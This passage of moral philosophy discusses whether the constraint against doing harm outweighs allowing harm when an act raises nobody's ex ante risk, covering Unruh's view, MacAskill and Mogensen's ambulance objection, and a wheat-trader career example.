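The most promising reply is based on each person's risk before the act. The drive is as likely to save any particular stranger in the distant future as to kill him. Unruh's *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) defends the view that when an act raises nobody's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The driver does slightly endanger pedestrians on her route, so the reason against doing harm is still stronger in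 their case, as most people would expect.

MacAskill and Mogensen had already objected to a similar reply. They describe an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town might be safer with such an ambulance, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it. This is a real difficulty for the reply, though people's intuitions about the ambulance are probably less firm than their belief that it is permissible to go shopping.

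Unruh's view again places many actions well within what is permitted, but it may also allow some of the jobs that 80,000 Hours advises against. If MacAskill's wheat trader does no more damage than her replacement would, and nobody can predict whom either of them will hurt, then her taking the job raises nobody's risk, and the stricter rule against doing harm would no longer count against it.
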